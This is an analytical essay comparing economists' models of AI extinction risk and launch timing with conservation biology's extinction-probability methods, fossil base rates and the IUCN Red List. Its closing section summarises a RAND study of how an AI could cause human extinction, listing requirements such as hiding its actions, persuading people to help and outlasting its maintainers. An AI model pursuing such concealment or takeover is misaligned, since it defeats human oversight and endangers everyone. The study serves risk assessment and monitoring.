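p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p(doom) is 19% if every step has a 50% chance. It is also about 19% if AI is certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of taking over, with p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%. The two cases differ in their benefits as well as their dangers. In this model, very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

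The planner compares growth of 1.75% a year under human control with much faster growth after a takeover. If the takeover brings 30% growth and the discount rate is 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of γ = 1.5 and conclude that AI must be almost completely safe before anyone builds it. Risk aversion explains only part of that result, which also depends on their assumption that life has zero utility at a subsistence level of consumption. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

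This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, compared with 6 years in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Replacing 430 with 6, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The case for near-perfect safety therefore depends on either a much higher value of life than people's ordinary choices suggest or some weight on losses the model leaves out.

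The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover with γ = 1.5, or at least 42 years after with γ = 1. At these minimum delays, the probability of extinction by year 200 is 100%, yet the planner still prefers the risky path because the discount rate gives so little weight to what comes later.

If nobody can stop the takeover, the planner can still ask what it would be worth to make it safe. With γ = 1, the largest share s of consumption worth giving up every year to remove a risk p is

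s = 1 − exp[−p × (10.8 + g/ρ)]

The 10.8 is the utility of today's consumption, and g/ρ is the value of future growth. For a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the shares are:

| Growth after takeover | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 97% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 87% | 76% | 72% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
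| 40% | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 85% |

Faster growth and greater patience both raise the share, because people have more to lose. The sacrifice is smaller than it looks after the first few years, because someone who gives up 87% of their consumption while it grows by 30% a year is back to today's standard of living in about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner infer from such figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. They may well be right, but their shares are the most that complete safety would be worth. To set a budget from these shares, a government would also need to know how much risk the money would remove, which Jones's spending model is meant to estimate.

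### When wealth and policy change the hazard

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell let the hazard depend on what people do. As Growiec and Prettner present the model, the hazard is

h = k × Cᵋ × xᵝ

C is consumption, and x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving up for safety. The constants k, ε and β are positive, so the hazard rises as people consume more and falls as they give up more of their output. Suppose ε and β are both 1, and the hazard is 0.5% a year when people consume all their output.

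- If output doubles and people still consume all of it, the hazard doubles to 1%.
- If output grows eightfold and people consume a quarter of it, they are twice as rich as before, but the hazard is 0.5% × 2 × ¼ = 0.25%.

Richer people are more willing to pay for safety, so the hazard can rise for a while and then fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the share it consumes falls towards zero fast enough. In Profile 2, by contrast, the extinction hazard stays at 0.5% whatever people do.

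Jones reports that Aschenbrenner and Trammell think speeding up growth may be the best way to get through the dangerous period sooner. If the hazard is 0.5% a year, shortening that period from 100 years to 50 cuts the total risk from 39% to 22%.

The argument that faster growth reduces risk holds if the danger comes from time spent at a certain level of wealth and technology, but not if each new invention carries a one-off risk. Faster growth would then bring the same risks closer together and leave less time to prepare. AI could pose either kind of risk. Growth also won't help if an AI with fixed goals takes over before anyone recognises the danger.

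### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the people alive today and measures the loss in years of their lives. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Not developing it is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

People alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Their risk of death would then be about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

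(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This compares launching now with never launching. A society could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the equivalent continuous rate r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Each year of waiting lowers the launch risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the launch risk is

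p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) ≈ 18.6%

If the risk is 50% today, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The next table adds assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Assumption added | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion, with γ = 0.26 | 20.6% | 8.4 years |

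The γ of 0.26 comes from studies of how people value longer lives. It applies to a person's total amount of discounted, quality-adjusted life, so it isn't comparable with the values of γ for consumption in the economists' models.

The speed of safety progress matters more than any of these additions. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait in the basic model is only 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3.4%. If the risk never falls, waiting achieves nothing, so the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

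Discounting delays the launch in the second row because most of the extra 1,360 years lie far in the future, while the years people risk losing are close. But if life after launch is much better, impatient people also want it to start sooner. When the improvement is unlimited, the threshold becomes

p = (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

which rises with the discount rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 9.1 years with no discounting and 3.6 years at 3%.

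Bostrom suggests building the system quickly and then pausing before full release, because he expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5%. Whether the risk is 20% or 50% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years. This is the combined length of the two faster periods, so the recommended pause depends directly on assumed rates that nobody has tested.

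An average also hides a conflict between old and young people over when to launch. Under the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model gives no weight to people not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the study of extinction. Including them could change the answer greatly. If extinction would prevent the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's example, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one in 1.6 billion, leaving other dangers aside.

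Bostrom said in a reply to readers under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this view as the whole of ethics, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the calculation, and his paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Haggstrom worries that politicians and AI companies will use the result anyway.

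One reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. With a gain of 1,400 years, the model supports the gamble only if the chance is at least 3%. But centuries ago it would have supported taking a 95% risk of ending humanity, and most people alive today would be glad that nobody did.

Haggstrom also objects that the model replaces people's actual preferences with a count of healthy years. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. The comparison is weaker than he suggests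 because, unlike a patient, whoever launches superintelligence would be accepting the risk for everyone else too.

The result also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives much longer. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait would rise from 9.4 to about 19.5 years.

The break-even risk can be high even if long lives are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. The average is 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must think that 1,400-year lives are extremely unlikely, that extra centuries are worth far less than the years people already expect, or that something besides lifespan matters.

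At a 97% risk, launching now is exactly as good as never launching, but waiting may be much better than either, so 97% is not an acceptable risk. In the version with risk aversion, Bostrom finds that if safety progress is 10% a year, the risk at the best launch date is never above about 22%, however high it starts. With progress of 50% a year, it is never above 4.2%. These are still very large risks, but they are far below 97%.

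### The same 10% risk in each model

Suppose everyone agrees that launching an advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing immediate extinction.

| Model | Assumptions | Highest risk at which to launch now | Advice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | γ about 1, growth rises to 10% | 35% | Launch |
| Jones | γ = 2, growth rises to 10% | 4.9% | Don't launch |
| Jones | γ = 2, and the death rate halves | 29% | Launch |
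| Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1, growth rises to 30% | 45% | Launch |
| Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1.5, growth rises to 30% | 0.28% | Don't launch |
| Bostrom | Risk falls by 10% a year | 18.6% | Launch |
| Bostrom | Risk falls by 50% a year | 3.4% | Wait about 19 months |

The probability of extinction is the same in every row, so people who agree on it can still disagree about whether to launch, and a better forecast would not settle their disagreement. They may value money or longer lives differently, or they may disagree about what AI would bring and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

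A new forecast changes the advice only if it crosses the relevant limit. If the estimate fell from 10% to 3%, someone using the second row would launch instead of refusing to, but someone using the first row would launch at either estimate.

A society could also reasonably decide to build the AI despite the risk and spend heavily on making it safer. In Jones's spending model, with an initial risk of 10% and the other values from the main case, the optimal spending is about 40% of GDP a year for ten years.

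Severity matters too. Jones considers only each person's chance of dying, so Profile 3, a 30% chance that 800 million people die, counts as a 3% risk of extinction if the catastrophe strikes at launch. A planner with γ = 2 would accept that risk but refuse a 10% chance of extinction.

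## How conservation biologists measure extinction risk

Unlike the economists who model AI risk, conservation biologists try to estimate the probability of extinction from data, usually for one species or one local population. Their main method, population viability analysis, uses past counts or records of births and deaths to project a population forward and calculate how likely it is to die out within a given time.

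### The simplest model

Wild populations grow and shrink by multiplication. A good year might raise a population by a third and a bad year cut it by a quarter, whatever its starting size. Biologists therefore track the logarithm of population size, which turns multiplication into addition. In the simplest model, the logarithm changes each year by a constant drift, μ, plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

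Morris, Doak and colleagues (1999), in *A Practical Handbook for Population Viability Analysis*, apply the model to Knowlton's cactus, a rare plant with one known site, in New Mexico:

1. Count the population over several years. Ten plots at the site held 231 plants in 1986 and 323 in 1997.
2. Find the average yearly change in the logarithm. Here μ = ln(323/231)/11 ≈ 0.030, or growth of about 3% a year. The scatter of the yearly changes around that average gives a σ of about 0.15.
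3. Choose a threshold that counts as extinction, in this case 10 plants.
4. Calculate the chance of falling to the threshold. It is about 6 in a million within a century and 14 in a million over all time.

Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, gives the formula for the last step. If the population starts at N₀, the threshold is Nₑ, and d = ln(N₀/Nₑ), then

F(T) = Φ((−μT − d)/(σ√T)) + exp(−2μd/σ²) × Φ((μT − d)/(σ√T))

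Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance that the population is below the threshold at time T. The second is the chance that it reached the threshold earlier but would have climbed back above it by then.

F(T) therefore depends on the length of the forecast, the drift, the variability, and how far the population starts above the threshold. The table starts with 1,000 animals, a threshold of 10, a drift of −0.05 (a typical decline of about 5% a year) and a σ of 0.3, then changes one number at a time.

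| Change | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None, over 50 years | 23% |
| 100 years instead of 50 | 67% |
| No drift | 3.0% |
| Half the variability | 3.2% |
| Ten times as many animals | 2.9% |

If the drift is zero or negative, extinction is certain eventually, even if the average population over all possible futures is growing. An analyst who looked only at that average would miss the danger. With a drift of −0.02 and a σ of 0.3, for example, the average rises by about 2.5% a year because a few lucky populations become enormous while most dwindle.

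The model also assumes that the future will resemble the years in which the population was counted, with no rare catastrophes. Morris and colleagues left an eleventh cactus plot out of the data because poachers had taken every plant in it in 1996. If poachers had a 0.1% chance each year of stripping the whole site, the extinction risk over a century would be about 10%, roughly 15,000 times the model's figure. Counting errors, however, usually lead the model to overstate the near-term risk, because they make the population look more variable than it is.

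### Rival measures and what they hide

A probability of extinction by year 50, which is 23% in the example, gives no hint that extinction is certain in the long run.

A population reaches quasi-extinction when it falls below a chosen threshold above zero. Biologists use this measure because the last few animals face dangers that the simple model leaves out, such as all the young being of one sex or adults failing to find mates. In *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting*, Holmes, Sabo and colleagues therefore consider only thresholds high enough for those dangers not to matter yet. The threshold greatly affects the result. For the 1,000 animals above, the probability of quasi-extinction within 50 years is 2.9% with a threshold of 1, 23% with a threshold of 10 and 69% with a threshold of 100. At that last threshold, a population that falls to 99 and recovers also counts the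 same as one that falls to 99 and dies out.

The mean time to extinction is the average time until the last individual dies. Profile 2, the constant extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, has a mean time of 1/0.005 = 200 years. A few very long survival times pull this mean above the median of 139 years, so the chance of extinction before year 200 is 63%. Profile 1 has a 10% risk at year 5 and none afterwards, so its mean time is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the risk at year 5 were 99%.

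Averaging only over the cases that end in extinction avoids an infinite mean. Profile 1 then has a mean of 5 years and looks far worse than Profile 2. For the cactus, the same calculation gives 114 years, although its probability of extinction is only 14 in a million. Morris and colleagues recommend the mean time only for populations with a negative drift, and even then they prefer the median. In one declining population of lesser prairie chickens, the mean time to reach 10 birds was 32 years (95% confidence interval 0 to 77) and the median was 29.

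The expected minimum population size is the smallest size the population reaches within a given period, averaged over all possible futures. Unlike the other measures, it reflects disasters that most individuals survive. If the human population would otherwise stay at eight billion, the three profiles compare as follows.

| Measure | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in 100 years | 10% | 39% | 0% |
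| Mean time to extinction | Infinite | 200 years | Infinite |
| Mean time if extinction happens | 5 years | 200 years | Not applicable |
| Expected minimum population over 100 years | 7.2 billion | 4.9 billion | 7.8 billion |

Profile 3 has a 30% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, so its expected minimum population is 240 million below eight billion. This shortfall equals the profile's expected deaths, so the measure is close to an expected loss. Like an expected loss, it has the same value whether the population is certain to halve or has a 50% chance of extinction.

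### The Red List's probability criterion

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List of Threatened Species, the best-known use of extinction probabilities. By 2025 its assessors had evaluated 172,620 species and classed 48,646 as threatened, according to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026).

A species can qualify as threatened under any one of five criteria. Criterion A covers rapid decline, B a small range, C a small and shrinking population, D a very small population, and E the probability of extinction by a fixed date. IUCN (2012) defines criterion E for the Critically Endangered and Endangered categories, and Our World in Data's *What does it mean for a species to be at risk* (2023) gives the threshold for Vulnerable. The last column shows each threshold as a constant hazard, calculated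 over the shortest period the rule allows.

| Category | Chance of extinction in the wild | Period | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or three generations | 6.9% |
| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or five generations | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% |

Where there are two periods, the longer one applies, up to a maximum of 100 years. A generation is the average age of the parents of newborns. For the Japanese eel it is 8.5 years, so three generations are 25.5 years and five are 42.5. For an animal with a generation of 25 years, three generations are 75 years and five are 125, which the maximum reduces to 100.

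Akçakaya and colleagues explain the reason for counting in generations in their discussion of criterion A. Hunting or habitat loss can reduce a long-lived species as quickly as a short-lived one, but the long-lived species recovers much more slowly, so a fixed number of years would understate its risk. Counting in generations also means that the same label can stand for very different yearly risks. A 50% chance of extinction over 75 years is a hazard of only 0.9% a year, about an eighth of the hazard a mouse would need to qualify as Critically Endangered.

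In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) describes the thresholds for its risk categories as necessarily subjective, because they divide a continuous risk into blocks. IUCN chose levels that put a useful number of species in each category.

Assessors tend to list species under criteria A to D more often than under E. Criterion E requires an estimated probability of extinction, and most species lack the data for one. A species is also more likely to meet at least one of the other four criteria than to meet E. The thresholds for A to D may be more cautious too, which IUCN considers reasonable when the evidence is incomplete.

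### Setting priorities by expected loss

Akçakaya and colleagues write that the Red List measures current extinction risk and that IUCN never meant it to be the only basis for priorities or funding. Many people nonetheless treat it as a ranking of which species to save first. A species in the highest category may be beyond help, while a modest sum could secure one in a lower category. Under IUCN's rules, priorities also depend on costs, logistics and the chances of success.

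The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a rule that includes most of this in his 1998 paper *The Noah's Ark Problem*. Noah has limited room and must choose which species to take on board. Weitzman ranks each species by

(distinctiveness + usefulness) × gain in survival probability ÷ cost

Distinctiveness is how much a species adds to the diversity of life, so a species with a close relative has little of it. Usefulness covers everything else people value about a species.

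- Protecting species A costs £1 million and cuts its extinction risk from 95% to 90%. Its distinctiveness and usefulness total 10 points, so it scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- Protecting species B also costs £1 million and cuts its risk from 30% to 10%. Its total is 4 points, so it scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Species A is more valuable and in far more danger, but Noah does more good by spending the money on B. The rule depends on how much each pound spent reduces expected loss, which can't be calculated from the probability of extinction alone.

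*A general relationship between extinction risk and carrying capacity* (Ball, Balmford and colleagues, 2024) uses about five billion simulations to study how a population's chance of extinction within 100 years changes with carrying capacity, the number of animals its habitat can support. Risk usually fell fastest with added capacity when it was roughly 65% to 75%, so adding a little habitat usually prevents the most extinctions among populations in that range. Ball and colleagues suggest extending priority to populations with a risk of 65% to 85%, other things being equal, though they note that rescuing these populations may cost more.

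Other biologists measure the loss in years of evolution. If a species dies out, we lose the evolutionary history it shares with no other living species. The history it shares with its relatives disappears only if they die out too.

- Two species split from each other 5 million years ago. Before that, their common ancestors spent 30 million years on a branch with no other living descendants.
- One of them has a 50% chance of extinction. If the other has a 10% chance, independently of the first, making the first species safe saves 0.5 × (5 + 0.1 × 30) = 4 million expected years of history.
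- If the other species has a 90% chance, it saves 0.5 × (5 + 0.9 × 30) = 16 million.

The first species has the same probability of extinction in both cases, but saving it is worth four times as much when its relative is likely to go extinct. The Zoological Society of London's EDGE programme uses this kind of expected loss to rank species for conservation. The calculation requires an extinction probability for every species on the branch.

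### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Biologists have argued for more than 25 years about how reliably population counts can predict extinction. In 1999 Donald Ludwig warned that short series of counts give very uncertain extinction probabilities. A year later, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner calculated that forecasts are reliable only for a period 10% to 20% as long as the one the counts cover. On that estimate, a reliable forecast for the next 100 years would need 500 to 1,000 years of data.

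The example of the 1,000 animals shows why. Suppose biologists have watched them for 20 years, know that σ is 0.3 and estimate the drift at −0.05. The standard error of the drift is σ/√20, or about 0.067, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18, where the population is collapsing, to +0.08, where it is growing. The formula gave a 23% chance of extinction within 50 years at the estimated drift, but across this interval the chance ranges from 0.01% to 99%.

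Barry Brook and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in 2000, when they tested viability analyses on 21 populations with long records and the forecasts closely matched what happened later. Ellner and others replied that the forecasts were right on average but remained very uncertain for any one population. Accuracy on average is therefore not enough for someone trying to save a particular species.

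Holmes and colleagues then found that 20 to 30 years of counts often gave intervals much narrower than the full range from 0 to 1. *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)* (Ellner and Holmes, 2008), written by one leading researcher from each side, explained why both results were correct. When the estimated risk was between 25% and 75%, the interval covered most of the possible range. But many of the vertebrates in the data varied little from year to year, with a median σ of 0.08, and for such populations the estimated risk is usually close to 0 or 1, where the intervals are narrower.

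Hakoyama developed this into a general result, with a new way of calculating the intervals. A 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time. In simulations covering 2,688 combinations of conditions, the new intervals missed it 5.3% of the time on average, while Fieberg and Ellner's missed it 27% of the time. In a 2026 summary, Hakoyama, in *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, concludes that a series of counts only 10% to 20% as long as the forecast can be enough. This reverses the earlier rule of thumb, but only under two conditions:

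- The true probability must be very low or very high. Ten to twenty years of counts can show that the risk over a century is below 10% if it is in fact tiny. The closer the true risk is to 10%, the longer the series has to be.
- The population must behave roughly as the simple model assumes. Hakoyama found that moderate counting errors and runs of good or bad years did little harm, but rare catastrophes and sudden lasting changes in conditions would need separate checks.

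Hakoyama applied the method to Japanese eel harvests from 1957 to 2020. IUCN lists the eel as Endangered because its numbers have fallen so much. The estimated probability of extinction within 100 years was 3 × 10⁻²² using catches of young eels and 4 × 10⁻⁸ using catches of older ones. Even the upper confidence limit for the older eels was 0.4%, compared with the 10% needed to list a species as Vulnerable. Hakoyama argues that listing species by their decline systematically overstates the risk to large populations and may draw effort away from species in more danger.

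The eel is probably in little danger of disappearing this century if the past 64 years are a fair guide. But a figure like 3 × 10⁻²² leaves out new diseases and changes in ocean currents, and the chance that one of these destroys the species is surely much higher. The figures are also low because they count only extinctions before the cut-off date. The estimated drift is negative for both sets of catches. If those estimates are right and the trends continue, extinction is certain under the model, after an average of about 340 years for the young eels and 210 for the older ones. The data for the young eels are also consistent with slight growth.

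Biologists agree more about comparisons. Morris and colleagues put little faith in any single probability but think the method can show which of two populations is in more danger. From the Yellowstone data, for example, they calculated that a population with 10 female grizzly bears was 31 times as likely to die out within a century as one with 47. The comparison assumes that both populations live in similar conditions, but many errors in the model affect both forecasts alike.

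### Testing forecasts that people act on

A public forecast of extinction can prevent it. When IUCN lists a species as threatened, governments may protect its habitat or ban hunting, and the species may then survive. Akçakaya and colleagues conclude that its survival can't show that the listing was wrong. The Mauritius kestrel, for example, was Critically Endangered in 1988, and only eight pairs remained around that time. By 1994 there were 56 to 68 pairs, which IUCN credits to a hunting ban. The kestrel may well have been in as much danger as its category implied.

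Researchers have therefore tested the criteria on cases where the listing could not have influenced the result. David Keith and colleagues took pairs of related species, one extinct and one still alive, and gave assessors data from before the extinction and before any Red List existed. The assessors put the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low ones, although they often interpreted the same evidence differently. Another study found that the criteria would have classed the passenger pigeon as threatened long before it disappeared from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century.

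A second method tests the criteria on simulated species. Researchers model a population on a computer, apply the criteria early in the simulation and let it run without any conservation measures. The criteria identified the doomed species long before they died out. These tests can cover thousands of extinctions, but their value depends on how realistic the simulations are. The retrospective tests use real extinctions, but far fewer of them, and researchers choose the cases knowing how they ended.

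Both kinds of test show that the criteria can separate species in great danger from species in little danger. The tests provide much weaker evidence that about 20% of species given a 20% chance of extinction would go extinct. Checking that would take many species with the same forecast and no conservation efforts to save them.

### Extinction debt

The ecologist David Tilman and colleagues introduced the term "extinction debt" in 1994 for species that are on course to die out while many of their members are still alive. In their model, habitat destruction doomed some species that then took generations to disappear. The strongest competitors could die out first, even though they were the most abundant before the destruction, because they were the slowest to spread to new sites.

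Long-lived plants are the clearest cases of extinction risk that Criterion E can miss, because its longest period is 100 years however slowly a species breeds. Suppose an island has 10,000 trees that each live for 400 years, and newly arrived rats eat every seed. The youngest trees have centuries left, so the chance of extinction within 100 years is practically zero. Unless something changes, though, the chance of extinction within 400 years is 100%. A biologist who noticed the lack of seedlings would recognize the danger immediately.

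A count taken soon after a sudden loss of habitat can also make a population look safer than it is. If half a forest disappears, the animals may crowd into the other half, so the count finds nearly as many as before. Ball and colleagues found in their simulations that a population above its new carrying capacity has a heightened risk of extinction until it settles at the lower level.

The extinction debt is a forecast of what will happen if conditions stay as they are, so people can sometimes prevent the extinctions. The island's trees would recover if someone removed the rats while enough trees could still produce seed. To estimate how late the removal could happen, biologists need to know how long the trees stay fertile, which they can't learn by counting living trees.

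## Where the analogy between endangered species and humanity fails

The IUCN Red List's *Homo sapiens* (2008) classifies humans as Least Concern because they are widespread, adaptable and increasing in number, and it identifies no need for conservation measures. A more recent catalogue, the Mammal Diversity Database's *Homo sapiens* page, gives humans' Red List status as Not Evaluated.

Criterion E, the Red List's rule on extinction probability, could produce a very different label than the 2008 assessment did. If assessors accepted Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, humans would count as Vulnerable. Under Profile 2, the constant extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of extinction over a century is 39%, and humans would count as Endangered. The 2008 assessors looked at population size and trend, which are no evidence about a technology that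 nobody has built yet.

Anyone who applies the methods of conservation biology to AI is relying on an argument like this:

1. Humanity is a species.
2. Species die out at rates that people can measure and through processes that they understand.
3. Extinction caused by AI would be another case of the same kind.
4. So the base rates and risk measures for species also apply to AI.

Humanity is a species, and biologists know a good deal about how species die out, but the claim that extinction caused by AI would be like the extinctions they have studied is weak. Basing policy on the result also requires assuming that losing humanity matters to us in much the same way as losing a species matters to a conservation agency.

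### Base rates from the fossil record

Researchers can estimate the natural risk of human extinction from how long humans have already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly hazard μ from natural causes, so the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

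- If the hazard were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. The true hazard is almost certainly lower.
- If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. The true hazard is probably lower than this too.

The table also includes a limit based on the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed, and two estimates based on the fossils of other species. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives.

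| Evidence | Yearly risk of extinction | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, near-certain limit | Below 1 in 14,000 | Below 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, likely limit | Below 1 in 87,000 | Below 0.11% |
| Genus *Homo*, likely limit | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below 0.011% |
| Fossil mammals, high estimate | 1 in 560,000 | 0.018% |
| Hominin species, which typically lasted 970,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.007% |

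Only a species that survived could make this calculation, so the long record of survival might be misleading. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias is small if how long humans took to develop science depended partly on luck. If the hazard had been high, the lucky survivors would mostly have developed science early and would now see a short record. In the simplest version of this model, correcting for the bias raises the near-certain limit by at most a fifth.

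A sceptic might use these figures as a starting point for AI and conclude that both groups of forecasters in the 2022 tournament exaggerated the risk. The experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. These annual risks are roughly 340 and 42 times the limit for the genus *Homo*.

But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to dangers that our ancestors also faced and that haven't grown since. Suppose AI adds a hazard h and has existed for a years. The chance of humanity's whole record is then

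exp(−200,000μ) × exp(−ha)

Before AI exists, a is zero, so the second factor is 1 for any value of h. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are therefore equally consistent with a deadly technology and a harmless one.

The same method gives a very weak limit for AI. Four years of survival since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put the likely limit on AI's hazard at a 44% chance of extinction a year. Humanity would have to survive alongside AI for about 460 years to rule out Profile 2's hazard by the same standard. The 44% limit also applies only to the AI systems of those four years, not to superintelligence.

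Nuclear weapons show how easily a new danger could exceed the natural limits. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the near-certain limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but the fossil record could not show that it is too high.

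Natural dangers may have grown as well. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* notes a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limits ignore how old threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Travel, for example, can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley. The limits are still useful because they show how much modern life must have increased a danger for it to reach a given level. Natural disease could carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year only if modern life had made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

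Survival records can also support a gloomier conclusion. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as humans. General intelligence may also be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, and Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this weakness. The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets a long line of related horseshoe crab species against a single human species. We also can't infer how long generally intelligent species usually last from one example.

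### A viability model of humanity

Population viability analysis works best for populations that dwindle. Applied to humanity, its simplest model gives an absurd result:

- Start with eight billion people, and count a fall to 10 people as extinction.
- Assume no growth and a yearly variation, σ, of 5%, far more than the world population has shown in the past century.
- The chance of extinction within 100 years is about 10⁻³⁶⁷.

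This is the chance that ordinary good and bad years will wipe us out. An analyst could add a rare catastrophe, like the poachers who might strip the cactus site. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance that AI kills everyone raises the result to 39%, but this repeats Profile 2, because the population data contribute nothing and the result depends entirely on a guessed 0.5%.

The causes of past extinctions are also a poor guide to human extinction. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, who thinks it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction. It would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. In the catastrophes Axios describes, people use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Unlike a drought, an attacker can search for survivors and wait for the right moment,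 so a large and growing population is little reassurance.

### What it would take to kill everyone

Another way to assess the danger is to ask what would physically have to happen for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, did this with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether AI could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try.

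- **Nuclear war.** The world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. Even if AI aimed them at the areas with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to contaminate all farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the attacker would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
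- **Heating the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's formal conclusions. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out AI doing so with pathogens. It called greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat" but was unsure what AI would contribute to that threat.

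Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

Governments can watch for some of these, for example by monitoring who makes the gases and whether robots can run a power station unaided. The list doesn't give a probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubts that such probabilities help policymakers much.

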